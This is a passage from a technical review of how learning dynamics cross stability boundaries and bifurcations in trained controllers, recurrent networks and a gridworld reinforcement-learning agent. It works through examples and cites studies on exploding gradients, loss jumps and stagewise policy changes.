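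Discounting, which gives less weight to later costs, has a similar effect. If the weight falls as e^(−δt), the cost is (1 + k²)/(2(k − 1) + δ). This diverges at k = 1 − δ/2, so there is still a barrier, but it is no longer at the true stability boundary, k = 1.

| Loss | Value at k = 1 | Best gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over all future time | Infinite | 2.414 |
| Cost up to time T | 2T | Below 1 if T < 1, above 1 if T > 1 |
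| Discounted cost, δ = 1 | 2 | 1.618 |
| Discounted cost, δ = 3 | 0.667 | 0.618 |
| Imitation of an expert with k = 2.414 | 2 | 2.414 |

The imitation loss in the last row is the squared difference between the student's and the expert's pushes, for inputs with a variance of 1. It depends only on the distance between their gains. Students with k = 0.9 and k = 3.93 therefore both have a loss of about 2.3, although the state diverges with k = 0.9 and returns to zero with k = 3.93.

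Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz (2021), in *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods*, used the displaced barrier. Their method starts with a controller that does nothing and discounts the future heavily enough to give it a finite cost. It then alternately improves the controller and reduces the discount. They proved that for linear systems this leads to a stable and nearly optimal controller. In the one-variable example, lowering δ from 3 to 0 moves the best gain from 0.618 to 2.414. The gain crosses the stability boundary when δ is 2, where the cost is still finite, at 1. They also proved that a single round of heavy discounting is not always enough. For any discount heavy enough to give the do-nothing controller in their example a finite cost, there is a system whose best controller under that discount is unstable.

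Even a cost over all future time is a barrier only if the starting states reveal the instability. In an example from Liu (2026), in *Boundary Collisions and Weak Excitation in LQR Policy-Gradient Flows*, the state has two parts:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 5√3 x₂

dx₂/dt = −k₁x₁ + (√14 − k₂)x₂

Every episode starts with x₂ at zero. If k₁ is also zero, x₂ stays at zero, and the cost is finite even when k₂ is so small that any disturbance to x₂ would grow without limit. Liu proved that gradient flow from an open set of stable starting gains reaches the stability boundary at k₁ = 0 and k₂ = √14 within a finite training time, with the cost falling throughout.

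The reason is how the cost depends on the slowest pattern of motion. Let y be the rate at which this pattern dies away and a be how strongly the starting states excite it. The pattern's contribution to the cost is proportional to a²/y. In Liu's example, training reduces a in proportion to y, so the contribution vanishes as y goes to zero. It would diverge if a stayed fixed. In a simulation of a similar system with three variables, the cost settled at about 0.70001 as y fell to one millionth.

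A little variation in the missing direction restores a weak barrier. If the starting states vary in that direction with a variance proportional to ε, the smallest value of y during training is proportional to √ε, so keeping the system ten times further from the boundary takes a hundred times as much variance. In the two-variable example with ε at 10⁻⁷, the smallest y was about 0.007. Ger and Barak's episodes start with random velocities as well as random positions, so they do not have this gap.

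### From chaos to a steady state

The boundaries discussed so far separate cases where the agent reaches its target from cases where it misses. In Vaidya's network, the boundary separates chaotic activity from a steady state, and the theory predicts when during learning the network will cross it.

The network has N units with random connections of overall strength g. When g is 1.3, the untrained network is chaotic. Its output y is a weighted sum of the units' responses, and it returns to all the units through a further set of random connections. Only the output weights learn, by the rule

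dwᵢ/dt = (α/N)(y* − y) tanh(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the activity of unit i, y* is a constant target and α is the learning rate. Vaidya sets the target to √N, so the scaled output ŷ = y/√N rises from 0 towards 1 as the network learns.

The returning signal calms the network because it drives the units towards the flat ends of the tanh curve, where they respond less to one another. For a very large network that learns slowly, Vaidya derives two conditions for the point at which the chaos ends:

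1 = g² ⟨φ′(√r z)²⟩

r = g² ⟨φ(√r z)²⟩ + ŷ²

Here φ is tanh, φ′ is its slope, r is the mean squared activity of a unit, and the angle brackets denote an average over a normally distributed z. Under the first condition, small disturbances neither grow nor die away as they pass through the network. Under the second, the activity comes partly from the other units and partly from the returning output. For g = 1.3, the solution is r ≈ 0.50 and ŷ ≈ 0.20. A more strongly connected network needs a larger output to become steady, and for g = 1.5 the critical ŷ is about 0.43.

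The learning rate α appears in neither condition, so it affects when the network crosses the boundary but not the critical output. The target affects whether the network crosses at all. On this theory, a network with g = 1.3 and a scaled target of 0.1 would stay chaotic however long it trained, because its output would never reach the critical value.

Vaidya compared the theory with simulations of 5,000 units at g = 1.3, using a learning rate of 0.007 per unit of the neurons' response time. As predicted, the rapid fluctuations disappeared when ŷ reached about 0.20, and the output then rose smoothly. The correlation between the network's activity at two moments fell over about 20 response times before the crossing, but afterwards it showed only the slow change due to learning. The average over 33 runs followed the predicted curves closely.

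That agreement depends on shifting the runs in time so that they all reach ŷ = 0.8 together. Vaidya made this adjustment because the delay before the output began to rise differed between runs, and the theory does not predict it. The simulations support the predicted shape of the learning curve and the critical output, but not the absolute time of the crossing in any one run. They also cover a single value of g and do not vary the learning rate, so the claim that α leaves the critical output unchanged rests on the theory. The calculation assumes a constant target and fixed recurrent connections, whereas in Ger and Barak's task the recurrent connections had to change before the origin could become stable.

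When Vaidya's network crosses the boundary, its output is only a fifth of the way to the target. The average output passes through the critical value without a jump, but the activity stops fluctuating, which makes the change easy to see.

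## How a behavioural bifurcation changes the gradient

Near some stability boundaries, a tiny change in an agent's weights moves its behavioural target a long way. If the loss depends on the target's position, the gradient becomes very large there, and a single update can move the weights much too far.

The equation for the behaviour determines the size of this effect. Take one parameter θ and one state variable x, with dx/ds = f(x, θ). At the target x*(θ), f is zero. This remains true as θ changes, for as long as the target exists, so

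f_x · dx*/dθ + f_θ = 0

and therefore

dx*/dθ = −f_θ / f_x

Here f_x and f_θ are the slopes of f with respect to x and θ. At a stable target, f_x is negative, and a small displacement dies away at the rate −f_x, called the recovery rate. The target's sensitivity to the parameter is therefore f_θ divided by the recovery rate. For the robot between two chargers, the parameter is the bias h, and f_h is 1. As h rises from 0 to 0.38, the recovery rate at the left target falls from 2 to 0.19, so the sensitivity rises from 0.5 to 5.3. At the fold, the recovery rate is zero and the sensitivity is infinite.

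If the loss depends on where the agent comes to rest, the gradient is

dL/dθ = L′(x*) · dx*/dθ

so it diverges at the fold too, unless L′(x*) happens to be zero there.

### Training that runs into a fold

Return to the simplest fold, now with a trainable parameter θ,

dx/ds = θ − x²

whose recovery rate at the target √θ is 2√θ. Suppose the agent should stop at −1, so that the loss is ½(√θ + 1)². No value of θ can make −1 a target, because the only equilibrium on the negative side is unstable. Training can still lower the loss by moving the target towards zero, and gradient flow does so at the rate

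dθ/dt = −½(1 + 1/√θ)

The parameter θ starts at 1, where it moves at a speed of 1. Its speed rises to 1.5 at θ = 0.25 and 5.5 at θ = 0.01, and grows without limit as θ approaches zero. Integrating the equation shows that θ reaches zero at t = 4(ln 2 − ½), or about 0.77. By then the loss has fallen smoothly from 2 to 0.5. The target then disappears, the state decreases towards minus infinity, and the formula for the loss no longer applies.

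A diverging gradient can also keep training away from a fold. If the agent should stop at 2, the loss is ½(√θ − 2)², and the gradient's upward push on θ grows without limit as θ approaches 0. The fold attracts or repels the learning process depending on which side of the vanishing target the desired position lies. The loss stays finite in both cases, whereas for some linear controllers an infinite loss blocks the crossing.

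### Why the loss may hardly change at the fold

The formula assumes that the agent has settled before the loss is measured, but a real episode may end before then. Suppose each episode starts at x = 1 and lasts 50 time units, and the loss depends on the final position.

| θ | Target | Final position | Sensitivity of the target | Sensitivity of the final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 5 | 5.0 |
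| 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.034 | 16 | 13 |
| 0 | 0 (the fold) | 0.020 | Infinite | 17 |
| −0.001 | None | −0.001 | None | 26 |
| −0.00365 | None | −1.00 | None | 7,100 |

The final position changes smoothly through the fold, where its sensitivity to θ is only 17. The loss becomes steep slightly beyond the fold. At θ = −0.00365, the state happens to pass −1 just as the episode ends, so the loss is almost zero even though the agent has no target. At θ = −0.0038, the state diverges to minus infinity before the episode ends. Longer episodes bring this cliff closer to the fold, to about θ = −0.00004 for an episode of 500 time units.

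The change in the target can also leave the gradient of the loss unaffected. If the agent should stop at zero, where the target vanishes, the loss is ½θ and its gradient is ½ all the way to the fold. The target's sensitivity to θ diverges, but L′(x*) goes to zero at the same rate, so their product stays constant.

In the steering task, the origin is an equilibrium for all weights, so f_θ is zero there and changing the weights cannot move the target. With several state variables, f_x is a matrix, and the formula diverges only if one of its eigenvalues goes to zero. The matrix stays invertible when a complex pair of eigenvalues crosses into instability, as in the steering task. The weights then strongly affect the agent's path around the target, in proportion to its starting distance from the target.

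### From discontinuous outputs to basin boundaries

Doya (1991), in *A Study of Learning Algorithms for Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, observed that a recurrent network's error sometimes rose abruptly during training. Gradient descent assumes that the error changes continuously with the weights, but a network's output can jump at a fold, or when an equilibrium gives way to a large oscillation. Although the points where such jumps occur make up a negligible fraction of parameter space, Doya argued that a network must pass through some of them to learn the most interesting tasks, such as storing several memories or producing a rhythm, and that in the worst case learning would never converge.

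Suppose, for example, that the robot between two chargers should stop at the midpoint, so the loss is ½x², and that training adjusts only the bias h. Training is slow, and the robot keeps its position as h changes. When the robot is at the left target, gradient flow raises h, which moves the target closer to the midpoint. The loss falls to 0.17 before the left target vanishes at h = 0.385. The robot then moves to x = 1.15, where the loss is 0.67. Gradient flow now lowers h until the right target vanishes at h = −0.385 and the robot returns to the left. The cycle takes about 2.9 units of training time and repeats for ever. It is possible because the loss depends on which target the robot occupies as well as on h; gradient flow on a single loss function cannot cycle. If every episode starts at x = −1 instead, training gets stuck at h = 0.385, because gradient flow moves h towards this value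 from both sides.

*Bifurcations in the learning of recurrent neural networks* (Doya, 1992) drew wider attention to the problem. Later authors credit it with showing that even a single-unit network can undergo a fold bifurcation during training, and that the resulting jump can make the desired output unreachable.

Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, corrected the idea that bifurcations are what makes gradients explode. They argued that crossing a bifurcation is neither necessary nor sufficient. What matters is whether the network's state ends up at a different attractor, and this can happen whenever the boundary between two basins moves past the state. They used Doya's one-unit example, which has a recurrent weight of 5 and an adjustable bias b. With a sigmoid response σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), its rule is

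x′ = 5σ(x) + b

This unit has two targets when b is between −2.66 and −2.34, with a fold at each end of that range. A run that starts at x = 0 ends near −1.78 if b is slightly below −2.5, and near 1.78 if b is slightly above. At b = −2.5, x = 0 lies exactly on the basin boundary, where each step multiplies a small deviation by 1.25. After 50 steps, the sensitivity of the state to b is about 280,000, even though there is no bifurcation at this value of b. The two folds do not affect these runs, because each fold removes a target that a run starting at x = 0 would not reach.

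For the same reason, a target can appear or disappear without affecting the loss if no training episode enters its basin. An experimenter who watches only the loss will miss the change, which may matter later when the agent starts from somewhere new.

Pascanu and colleagues described the region of exploding gradients as a steep wall in the loss. An ordinary update at the wall can move the weights far away and undo earlier learning. Their remedy is gradient clipping, the cap on the gradient's length that Ger and Barak used in the steering task. Clipping limits the damage from a single update, but training can still cross a boundary. In the example of the simplest fold, limiting the speed of θ to 1 would only postpone the loss of the target from t = 0.77 to t = 1.

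### Two theorems for piecewise-linear networks

The link between bifurcations and gradients remained informal until Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, proved it for one class of networks. Their networks follow the rule

z′ = A z + W max(z, 0) + h

where A is a diagonal matrix, W connects the units and h is a constant. Because max(z, 0) has a kink only at zero, the signs of the activities divide the state space into regions, and the rule is linear within each region.

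Their first theorem concerns a target that moves off to infinity as one of its eigenvalues approaches 1, which they call a degenerate transcritical bifurcation. They proved that the gradient of the loss then tends to infinity for every starting point in the target's basin. For example, a single unit with negative activity follows the rule z′ = az + h, so its target is h/(1 − a) and the target's sensitivity to a is h/(1 − a)². With h = −1, the target is −10 and the sensitivity is −100 when a is 0.9. When a is 0.99, the target is −100 and the sensitivity is −10,000. In an ordinary fold, the target's position stays finite.

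The second theorem says that the gradient goes to zero at a border collision, where a target reaches the border between two regions and its behaviour changes qualitatively. The single unit shows how this differs from a smooth fold if its slope is 0.5 for negative activity and 1.5 for positive activity. When h is negative, the unit has a target at 2h and an unstable equilibrium at −2h. The two meet at zero as h rises to zero, and neither exists when h is positive. Recovery does not slow down as they approach each other, because a small deviation from the target halves at every step until the collision. The sensitivity of the target to the slope on the negative side is 4h, which goes to zero at the collision.

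The proof of this theorem deals with the weights that multiply the activity of the unit at the border. These weights have no effect when that activity is zero, but the constant h can. In the one-unit example, the target's sensitivity to h is 2 until the collision, so training can still cross the boundary by changing h. A vanishing gradient also does not rule out a jump in the loss. Eisenmann and colleagues point out that the gradients can explode immediately after the collision if the target survives but becomes unstable.

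Both theorems hold only for piecewise-linear networks, but these can be any size, with or without external inputs. The theorems leave out many bifurcations, including those in which a target starts to oscillate. The proofs also describe runs that have converged to a target, so the effect can be weaker when an episode ends early, as in the table above.

To test the connection, Eisenmann and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds a network's fixed points and cycles and calculates them exactly. They trained a network to reproduce a cycle of 16 states while letting only two of its parameters change, so they could draw the bifurcation curves and the loss on the same map. When training crossed a curve, the loss jumped and the gradient suddenly grew. They also trained a network with 272 parameters on voltage recordings from a rodent's nerve cell. At one point in training, the network already reproduced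 the cell's activity quite well, but then its loss jumped because a target had moved off to infinity and the network's state diverged with it.

A method called generalized teacher forcing can prevent this kind of divergence during training. At each step, it replaces the network's state by a mixture of that state and one inferred from the data:

z̃ = (1 − α)z + αz_data

The mixture multiplies the effect of earlier states on later ones by 1 − α per step. If the norms of A and W add up to r, which is greater than 1, any α between 1 − 1/r and 1 keeps the combined factor below 1, and no target of the forced network can diverge to infinity. For r = 1.25, α has to exceed 0.2. In one example, a ten-unit network trained with α = 0.1 had a smooth loss curve, while the loss curve of one trained with gradient clipping alone had several sharp jumps.

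The guarantee applies to the network only while the data are steering it. Suppose one unit has a slope of 1.1 and α is 0.2. During training, a deviation shrinks by 12 per cent per step, because 0.8 × 1.1 is 0.88. If the unit then runs on its own, the deviation grows by 10 per cent per step. As with imitation learning, the training loss can be smooth even when the behaviour that follows is unstable. In practice, the method adjusts α during training.

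Eisenmann and colleagues also tried crossing a boundary on purpose. When a network was stuck with an unsuitable fixed point, they checked whether an update ten times the usual size would carry it across a bifurcation. On average over six runs, this look-ahead sped up learning.

### Why learning narrows to one or two directions

A network with many weights could respond to a large gradient in many ways. Hazelden and Shea-Brown try to explain which response occurs, and why improving one part of a task may worsen another.

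Their argument starts with the accumulation of small effects. Let α now be the network's displacement along the direction in which recovery is slowest, let μ be the distance of the weights from the bifurcation, and let α′ = g(α, μ) be the rule for one step. The sensitivity y = dα/dμ then follows

y′ = g_α · y + g_μ

At each step, the change in μ gives the state a push g_μ, and the multiplier g_α determines how much of the earlier pushes remains. If the push is 1 at every step, the sensitivity levels off at 2 when the multiplier is 0.5 and at 10 when it is 0.9. When the multiplier is exactly 1, the pushes never fade, and the sensitivity reaches 100 after 100 steps. In this case, the sensitivity measured over the whole run of T steps grows as T^(3/2), so a run four times as long is eight times as sensitive. This growth is the finite-time version of dividing by the recovery rate.

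At some bifurcations, the equilibrium stays in place and only its stability changes. The push g_μ is then proportional to the displacement α, so it is zero for a network that rests exactly at the equilibrium. The amplification therefore depends on where the training runs start as well as on the weights.

The next step is to see what this does to the other directions. A network with 32 units can deviate from its equilibrium in 32 independent directions. Near a typical bifurcation, only one of them recovers slowly, and in the others the effects of a weight change soon fade. The weights therefore affect the network's activity mainly through their effect on the single number μ. In symbols, the matrix of all sensitivities is approximately

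dh/dθ ≈ (dα/dμ) · v · (dμ/dθ)

where h is now the network's activity and v is the slow direction. Such a matrix has rank one. Every error in the network's activity has to pass through it to reach the weights, so almost every update moves the weights along the same line, the one that changes μ fastest. When a target is about to give way to an oscillation, a complex pair of eigenvalues recovers slowly, and the activity has two slow directions instead of one.

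This bottleneck creates conflicts between subtasks. Let a₁ measure how well the error of one subtask lines up with the amplified change in activity, and let a₂ do the same for another. The total loss is the sum of the two losses, and under gradient flow

dL₁/dt ≈ −c a₁(a₁ + a₂),  dL₂/dt ≈ −c a₂(a₁ + a₂)

where c is positive. If a₁ is 3 and a₂ is −1, the first loss falls at a rate of 6c while the second rises at a rate of 2c. The total loss falls at a rate of 4c, so gradient descent is working as it should. If a₂ is zero, the second subtask makes no progress until other directions matter again. Hazelden and Shea-Brown call this "tunnel vision".

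### Tests of the theory

To check the approximation, Hazelden and Shea-Brown built networks of 32 tanh units, each with a known bifurcation. They hid the slow direction by rotating it at random among all the units and coupling it weakly to the other directions. Then they located the bifurcation numerically and calculated how the network's activity depended on all 1,056 weights and biases. They did this at 14 distances from the bifurcation, for five random versions of each network. The effective rank in the table measures how many directions contribute appreciably, and the last column gives the error in the theory's prediction of the full sensitivity matrix. The figures are averages at the smallest distance from the bifurcation.

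| Bifurcation | Expected rank | Effective rank | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitchfork (one target splits into two) | 1 | 1.04 | 0.7% |
| Transcritical (two equilibria exchange stability) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.8% |
| Fold | 1 | 1.01 | 3.3% |
| Flip (alternation between two states) | 1 | 1.07 | 8.4% |
| Neimark–Sacker (circling) | 2 | 2.08 | 7.5% |

The predictions used only the slow directions and were not fitted to the measured sensitivities. This is good evidence that the mathematics works in a large network when one bifurcation dominates. But the experimenters had built an isolated bifurcation into each network, so the test cannot show how often ordinary training produces one.

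A second experiment used a network that had to learn its own attractors. Depending on its starting state, the network had to settle at one of two fixed points or enter an orbit. It trained on all three outcomes at once and had to display them through the same two outputs. Near step 8,800, the loss for the fixed points dropped abruptly as the corresponding attractors formed, while the loss for the orbit rose and the effective rank collapsed. The rank stayed low for much of the remaining training, and the network took far longer to learn the orbit. It eventually learned both, so the delay was not due to a lack of capacity.

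The theory correctly predicted the signs of most of the main changes in the two losses. A few predictions were far off, which Hazelden and Shea-Brown attribute to moments when more than one direction mattered. They also tried to repair the training process by identifying the most sensitive directions at every update and shortening the step only along those directions. Correcting one direction did not remove the large swings in the loss, but correcting three produced a smooth, steady decline. One would expect three if the fixed points contributed one direction and the orbit two, though they did not establish that these were the directions involved. The failure of the single correction shows that the rank-one picture is too simple for this task as a whole.

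### Do bifurcations explain jumps in the loss?

Eisenmann and colleagues report that Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues had earlier looked for a link between bifurcations and jumps in performance, in *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (2019), but did not find one.

Ribeiro and colleagues explain difficult losses differently, by how far one step of the network can separate two nearby states. If every step brings states closer together, the slope of the loss has an upper limit that does not depend on sequence length. If a step can move them further apart, the upper limits on both the slope and the curvature grow exponentially with sequence length. Because these are only upper limits, a loss with large limits may be rough but is not necessarily so.

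In one example, all the weights of a small network were multiplied by a factor s, where s = 1 gave the network that had generated the data. The network behaved chaotically for s between about 0.9 and 1.45, and the loss had many local minima over the same range. These minima occurred throughout the chaotic region, including near the correct weights, so training could not get past them by crossing a single boundary.

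Rehmer and Kroll (2022) reached a conclusion closer to Doya's in *The effect of the forget gate on bifurcation boundaries and dynamics*. In a one-unit network, x′ = tanh(wx + b), they found large gradients along the bifurcation boundary and small ones elsewhere. When they started training at w = 1.02, just beyond the boundary at w = 1, a large early update moved the weights into a flat region, and training then took many steps to reach the best value, about 0.53.

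They suggest that this helps explain the success of networks with a forget gate, which carries over part of the old state at every step. Without the gate, and with b at zero, the unit starts to alternate between two states when w falls below −1. The gate's usual initial settings move this boundary to between about −6 and −16, which training is unlikely to reach. The gate does not move the boundary at w = 1, however, so it removes only part of the hazard.

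These findings conflict less than they seem to. Rehmer and Kroll mapped the sensitivity of the network's state, which shows boundaries whether or not a task depends on them. Eisenmann and colleagues trained networks to reproduce rhythms, so their loss depended directly on the attractor. In a task with short sequences, or one whose runs never reach the affected attractor, the same bifurcation could leave the loss almost unchanged. Some tasks should therefore show no jumps, and their absence there is not evidence against the link in other tasks.

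A large gradient is also poor evidence of a bifurcation. Consider

dx/ds = θ − 0.01x − x³

This system has exactly one target for every value of θ, and it is always stable. Yet its recovery rate at θ = 0 is 0.01, so its sensitivity there is 100. At θ = 0.01, the target is at 0.2 and the sensitivity has fallen to 7.7. If training moves θ from −0.01 to 0.01, the gradient has a tall, narrow peak, and the target moves from −0.2 to 0.2 without any qualitative change. In a large network, such a slow direction would also concentrate the updates.

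For this reason, Hazelden and Shea-Brown treat a peak in sensitivity and a collapse in rank only as signs of where to look for a bifurcation.

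## Stages of reinforcement learning and changes of goal in a gridworld

Most of the agents so far had too many possible states for anyone to check where they end up from every starting point. A gridworld, in which an agent moves between the cells of a grid, can be small enough to check completely. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained agents in one and found that they went through a series of policies (a policy gives the probability of each action in each state), staying with each for a long time and then changing quickly to the next. Only some of these changes affect where the agent ends up.

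### A mouse, cheese and a corner

The grid has 11 by 11 open cells surrounded by a wall. A mouse starts in one cell and a piece of cheese lies in another. At every step the mouse moves up, down, left or right, or stays put if the wall is in the way. An episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese, or after 64 steps. If the mouse arrives on step T, the return is γ^(T−1), and if it never arrives, the return is zero. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so shorter routes give higher returns. With γ at 0.98, the return is 0.83 if the mouse arrives on step 10 and 0.68 if it arrives on step 20.

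The cheese is in the top-left corner in a fraction 1 − α of the episodes and in a random cell in the rest. An agent that always goes to the corner therefore does well in many episodes while ignoring the cheese.

The agent is a network of about 197,000 parameters, with 15 convolutional layers and a small feedforward part. It sees the whole grid and has no memory. Elliott and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. For each update, the current policy plays 9,600 episodes, and the algorithm makes each action the mouse took more likely, in proportion to the discounted reward that followed. A full run has 8,138 updates. Since the mouse and the cheese can occupy only 14,520 pairs of cells, the researchers could calculate the exact expected return at any point in training. The regret G is the best possible expected return minus the agent's.

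The network starts with nearly random moves and soon reaches the first policy in this table. The third column gives figures for episodes with randomly placed cheese, calculated by counting the pairs of cells.

| Policy | What the mouse does | How often it reaches the cheese | Where it ends up otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| π¹ | Moves up or left with equal probability, whatever the state | 8.3% | The corner |
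| π²ᵃ | Takes a shortest route to the corner, ignoring the cheese | 8.3% | The corner |
| π²ᵇ | Takes a shortest route to the corner, by way of the cheese if possible | 29.2% | The corner |
| π³ | Takes a shortest route to the cheese | 100% | – |

To detect these policies automatically, Elliott and colleagues represented each policy as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of the four moves in each of the 14,520 states. Each row of the table describes a point or a region in this space. They counted a network as in a phase when its distance from the corresponding point or region was below 15 per cent of the maximum. Cut-offs between 12 and 16 per cent gave similar timings, but higher ones detected π²ᵇ too early.

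### Which transitions change the target

The cheese stays still during an episode, so its position is part of the context, and the state is the mouse's position. Under π¹, π²ᵃ and π²ᵇ, a mouse that does not meet the cheese along the way ends up in the corner. The move from π¹ to π²ᵃ or π²ᵇ therefore changes the mouse's route but keeps the corner as its target.

The route still affects how often the mouse finds the cheese. Suppose the cheese is in the centre of the grid and the mouse starts in the bottom-right corner. Under π¹ the mouse meets the cheese about a quarter of the time, and under π²ᵇ it always does. But if the mouse starts above the cheese or to the left of it, as it does in 85 of the 120 possible starting cells, π²ᵇ takes it to the top-left corner. The cheese becomes the target in the transition to π³, after which the mouse goes to the cheese from all 120 cells and no longer comes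 to rest in the corner.

Elliott and colleagues classify the phases by the moves, so the targets described here are inferred from the published policies. This inference is fairly safe because the network has no memory, so pushing the mouse to another cell has the same effect as starting it there. However, a network within the 15 per cent cut-off might not follow the listed policy exactly in every state.

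The target can also change in two steps. A few runs passed through another phase, 2c, in which the mouse takes the best route if the cheese is level with it or to its left, but never moves right. In some runs, the same happens with up and down. A mouse that behaves this way reaches randomly placed cheese from at least 54 per cent of starting positions, compared with 29 per cent under π²ᵇ.

A simple model shows how smoothly changing probabilities can produce an abrupt change of target. A mouse starts in the top-left corner, ten cells from the cheese at the right-hand end of the top row. It steps right with probability p and otherwise tries to step left. It takes about 800 steps on average to reach the cheese if p is 0.4, and about 40 if p is 0.6. Since an episode lasts 64 steps, the mouse remains near the corner in most episodes when p is 0.4 and reaches the cheese in most episodes when p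 is 0.6. The average direction of travel reverses at p = ½.

After a network reaches π³, its parameters keep changing but its policy hardly changes. The evidence comes from a measure of how finely tuned the parameters are.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures a solution's complexity. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines it by volume. Near a minimum of the loss, the parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum occupy a volume that shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε shrinks. Halving a small ε divides this volume by roughly 2^λ, so λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters with half the error.

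If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc with area proportional to ε, so λ is 1. When d parameters all affect the loss in this way, λ is d/2, and redundancy makes it smaller. In the two-weight network from earlier, every point with ab = 1 has zero loss, so the settings with loss within ε of the minimum form a strip along a curve. The width of the strip is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½ even though there are two weights.

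For the mouse, the regret takes the place of the loss. Elliott and colleagues could not calculate λ exactly for so large a network, so they estimated it. They started from the trained parameters and ran gradient descent with added noise and a pull back towards the starting point. The estimate is 1,000 times the average amount by which the regret rose during this wandering. (The factor of 1,000 is a setting of the method, which also determines how strongly the regret restrains the wandering.)

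They did this for 25 models trained with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. The mean estimate was 28.42 (standard deviation 5.65) in π¹, 126.17 (47.04) in π²ᵇ and 328.69 (85.21) in π³. The estimate rose rapidly at each transition, as the regret fell. If all the network's parameters mattered independently, λ would be about 99,000, so the parameters can still vary a great deal even under the most complex policy.

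The estimates contain some information that the regret does not. In the 23 runs with all three phases, a statistical test ruled out a linear relationship between the two. The overall size of the weights grew steadily throughout training, without steps. Within π³, the estimate gradually fell in every run although the regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to a shift during training towards simpler representations of the same behaviour.

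The ranking of the three phases is more trustworthy than the estimated values. An estimate of 328.69 means that the wandering networks had an average regret about 0.33 above the optimum. The regret of π²ᵇ is only 0.37, so the estimate describes a fairly wide neighbourhood of the solution, whereas the definition concerns the limit of very small errors.

Elliott and colleagues also estimated λ using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. In these episodes π²ᵇ and π³ are equally good, since both take the mouse straight to the corner, but the estimate still often had a spike or a sudden change of slope when the network moved from one to the other. A change of target may therefore leave a trace in the region around the parameters even in contexts where behaviour looks the same. These estimates varied much more between runs, so they could not yet be used to warn reliably of such a change.

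### Why a Bayesian learner would switch abruptly

The theory behind these measurements concerns Bayesian learning, which gives every setting of the parameters a probability and updates those probabilities as data come in, rather than moving a single setting along a path. Elliott and colleagues adapted this to reinforcement learning by making the probability of a setting proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nG), where n is the number of episodes and G is the regret estimated from them.

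A region of parameter space can have a high total probability because its regret is low or because it contains many settings that are nearly as good as its best one. After n episodes, a setting counts as nearly as good if its regret is within about 1/n of the minimum. The volume of such settings is about (1/n)^λ, so the region's total probability is roughly proportional to e^(−nG) · n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this is called the free energy,

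F = nG + λ log n

plus smaller terms. The region with the lowest free energy has the most probability.

Compare a simple region 1 with a more complex region 2 that has a lower regret. Let δG = G₁ − G₂ and δλ = λ₂ − λ₁, both positive. Then

F₁ − F₂ = n δG − δλ log n

For moderate n the second term can win, and the probability concentrates on the simpler region. For large n the first term always wins. The balance tips at the critical sample size n*, where

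n*/log n* = δλ/δG

For the change from π²ᵇ to π³ at α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the mean estimates give δλ = 328.69 − 126.17 = 202.52. The regret of π³ is zero. The regret of π²ᵇ comes from episodes in which the mouse misses the cheese and sums to 0.373 over all pairs of cells. The ratio of δλ to the difference in regret is about 542, so n* is about 4,570 episodes. The switch is sharp, with the odds in favour of π³ reaching 100 to 1 only 14 episodes later.

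This kind of shift is a Bayesian phase transition. It changes only the ranking of the two regions, like the equal-loss point in the weight-decay model and unlike a fold.

### From Bayesian learning to gradient training

Gradient descent moves only to neighbouring parameter settings, so it has no direct access to the ranking of distant regions. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) nevertheless proposed that a Bayesian phase transition underlies each sudden transition in training, which they called the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. They studied a small network that compresses six features into two dimensions, and confirmed that its Bayesian probabilities jump from one arrangement of the features to another as the sample grows. Ordinary training went through the same arrangements, with the loss falling and the estimated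 λ rising in "opposing staircases".

This and its extension to the mouse remain conjectures. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent, though it adds that stochastic gradient descent can be derived as an approximation to a Bayesian update. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) treats the influence of this kind of geometry on gradient training as an open question.

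In the worked example, n* is 4,570, less than half of a single training batch, yet in the run that Elliott and colleagues show in detail, the mouse was still heading for the corner after about 2,000 updates, or 19 million episodes. n* also depends on the size of the reward. If the cheese were worth ten times as much, n* would drop to about 310, though the best policies would be the same. Elliott and colleagues therefore predict only that training should have plateaus and sudden drops in regret, and that λ should rise at the drops.

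The experiments agree with both predictions but give only limited support to the Bayesian explanation, because a network passing a series of saddles would also move from simple solutions to more complex ones in sudden steps. The theorem's conditions also may not hold here. It assumes that the policy depends analytically on the parameters, which is not true of a network with ReLU units, and it compares local minima of the regret. Training leaves π²ᵇ while the training settings stay fixed, so either noise moves the network out of a minimum or the plateau was never a minimum.

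The plateau at π²ᵇ may have a simpler cause in the training algorithm. This version of REINFORCE learns nothing from an episode with a return of zero. At α = 0.6, a mouse that follows π²ᵇ misses the cheese in more than 40 per cent of episodes, and these are the episodes that could teach it to move right or down. It can learn those moves only if it happens to make enough of them to reach the cheese. In the model with probability p, such successes are rare while p is well below ½ and common once it is above. A slow rise in p could therefore speed up learning sharply as the mouse stops staying near the corner. The change in behaviour would then help to cause the sudden step in training. Elliott and colleagues did not test this, but if the explanation is correct, restarting the mouse near cheese that lies below it or to its right should shorten the plateau.

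### How α and γ change the sequence

Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 networks for each of twelve combinations of settings, with α from 0.4 to 0.7 and γ at 0.97, 0.98 or 0.99. All the networks reached π¹ early, at a time that did not depend on the settings.

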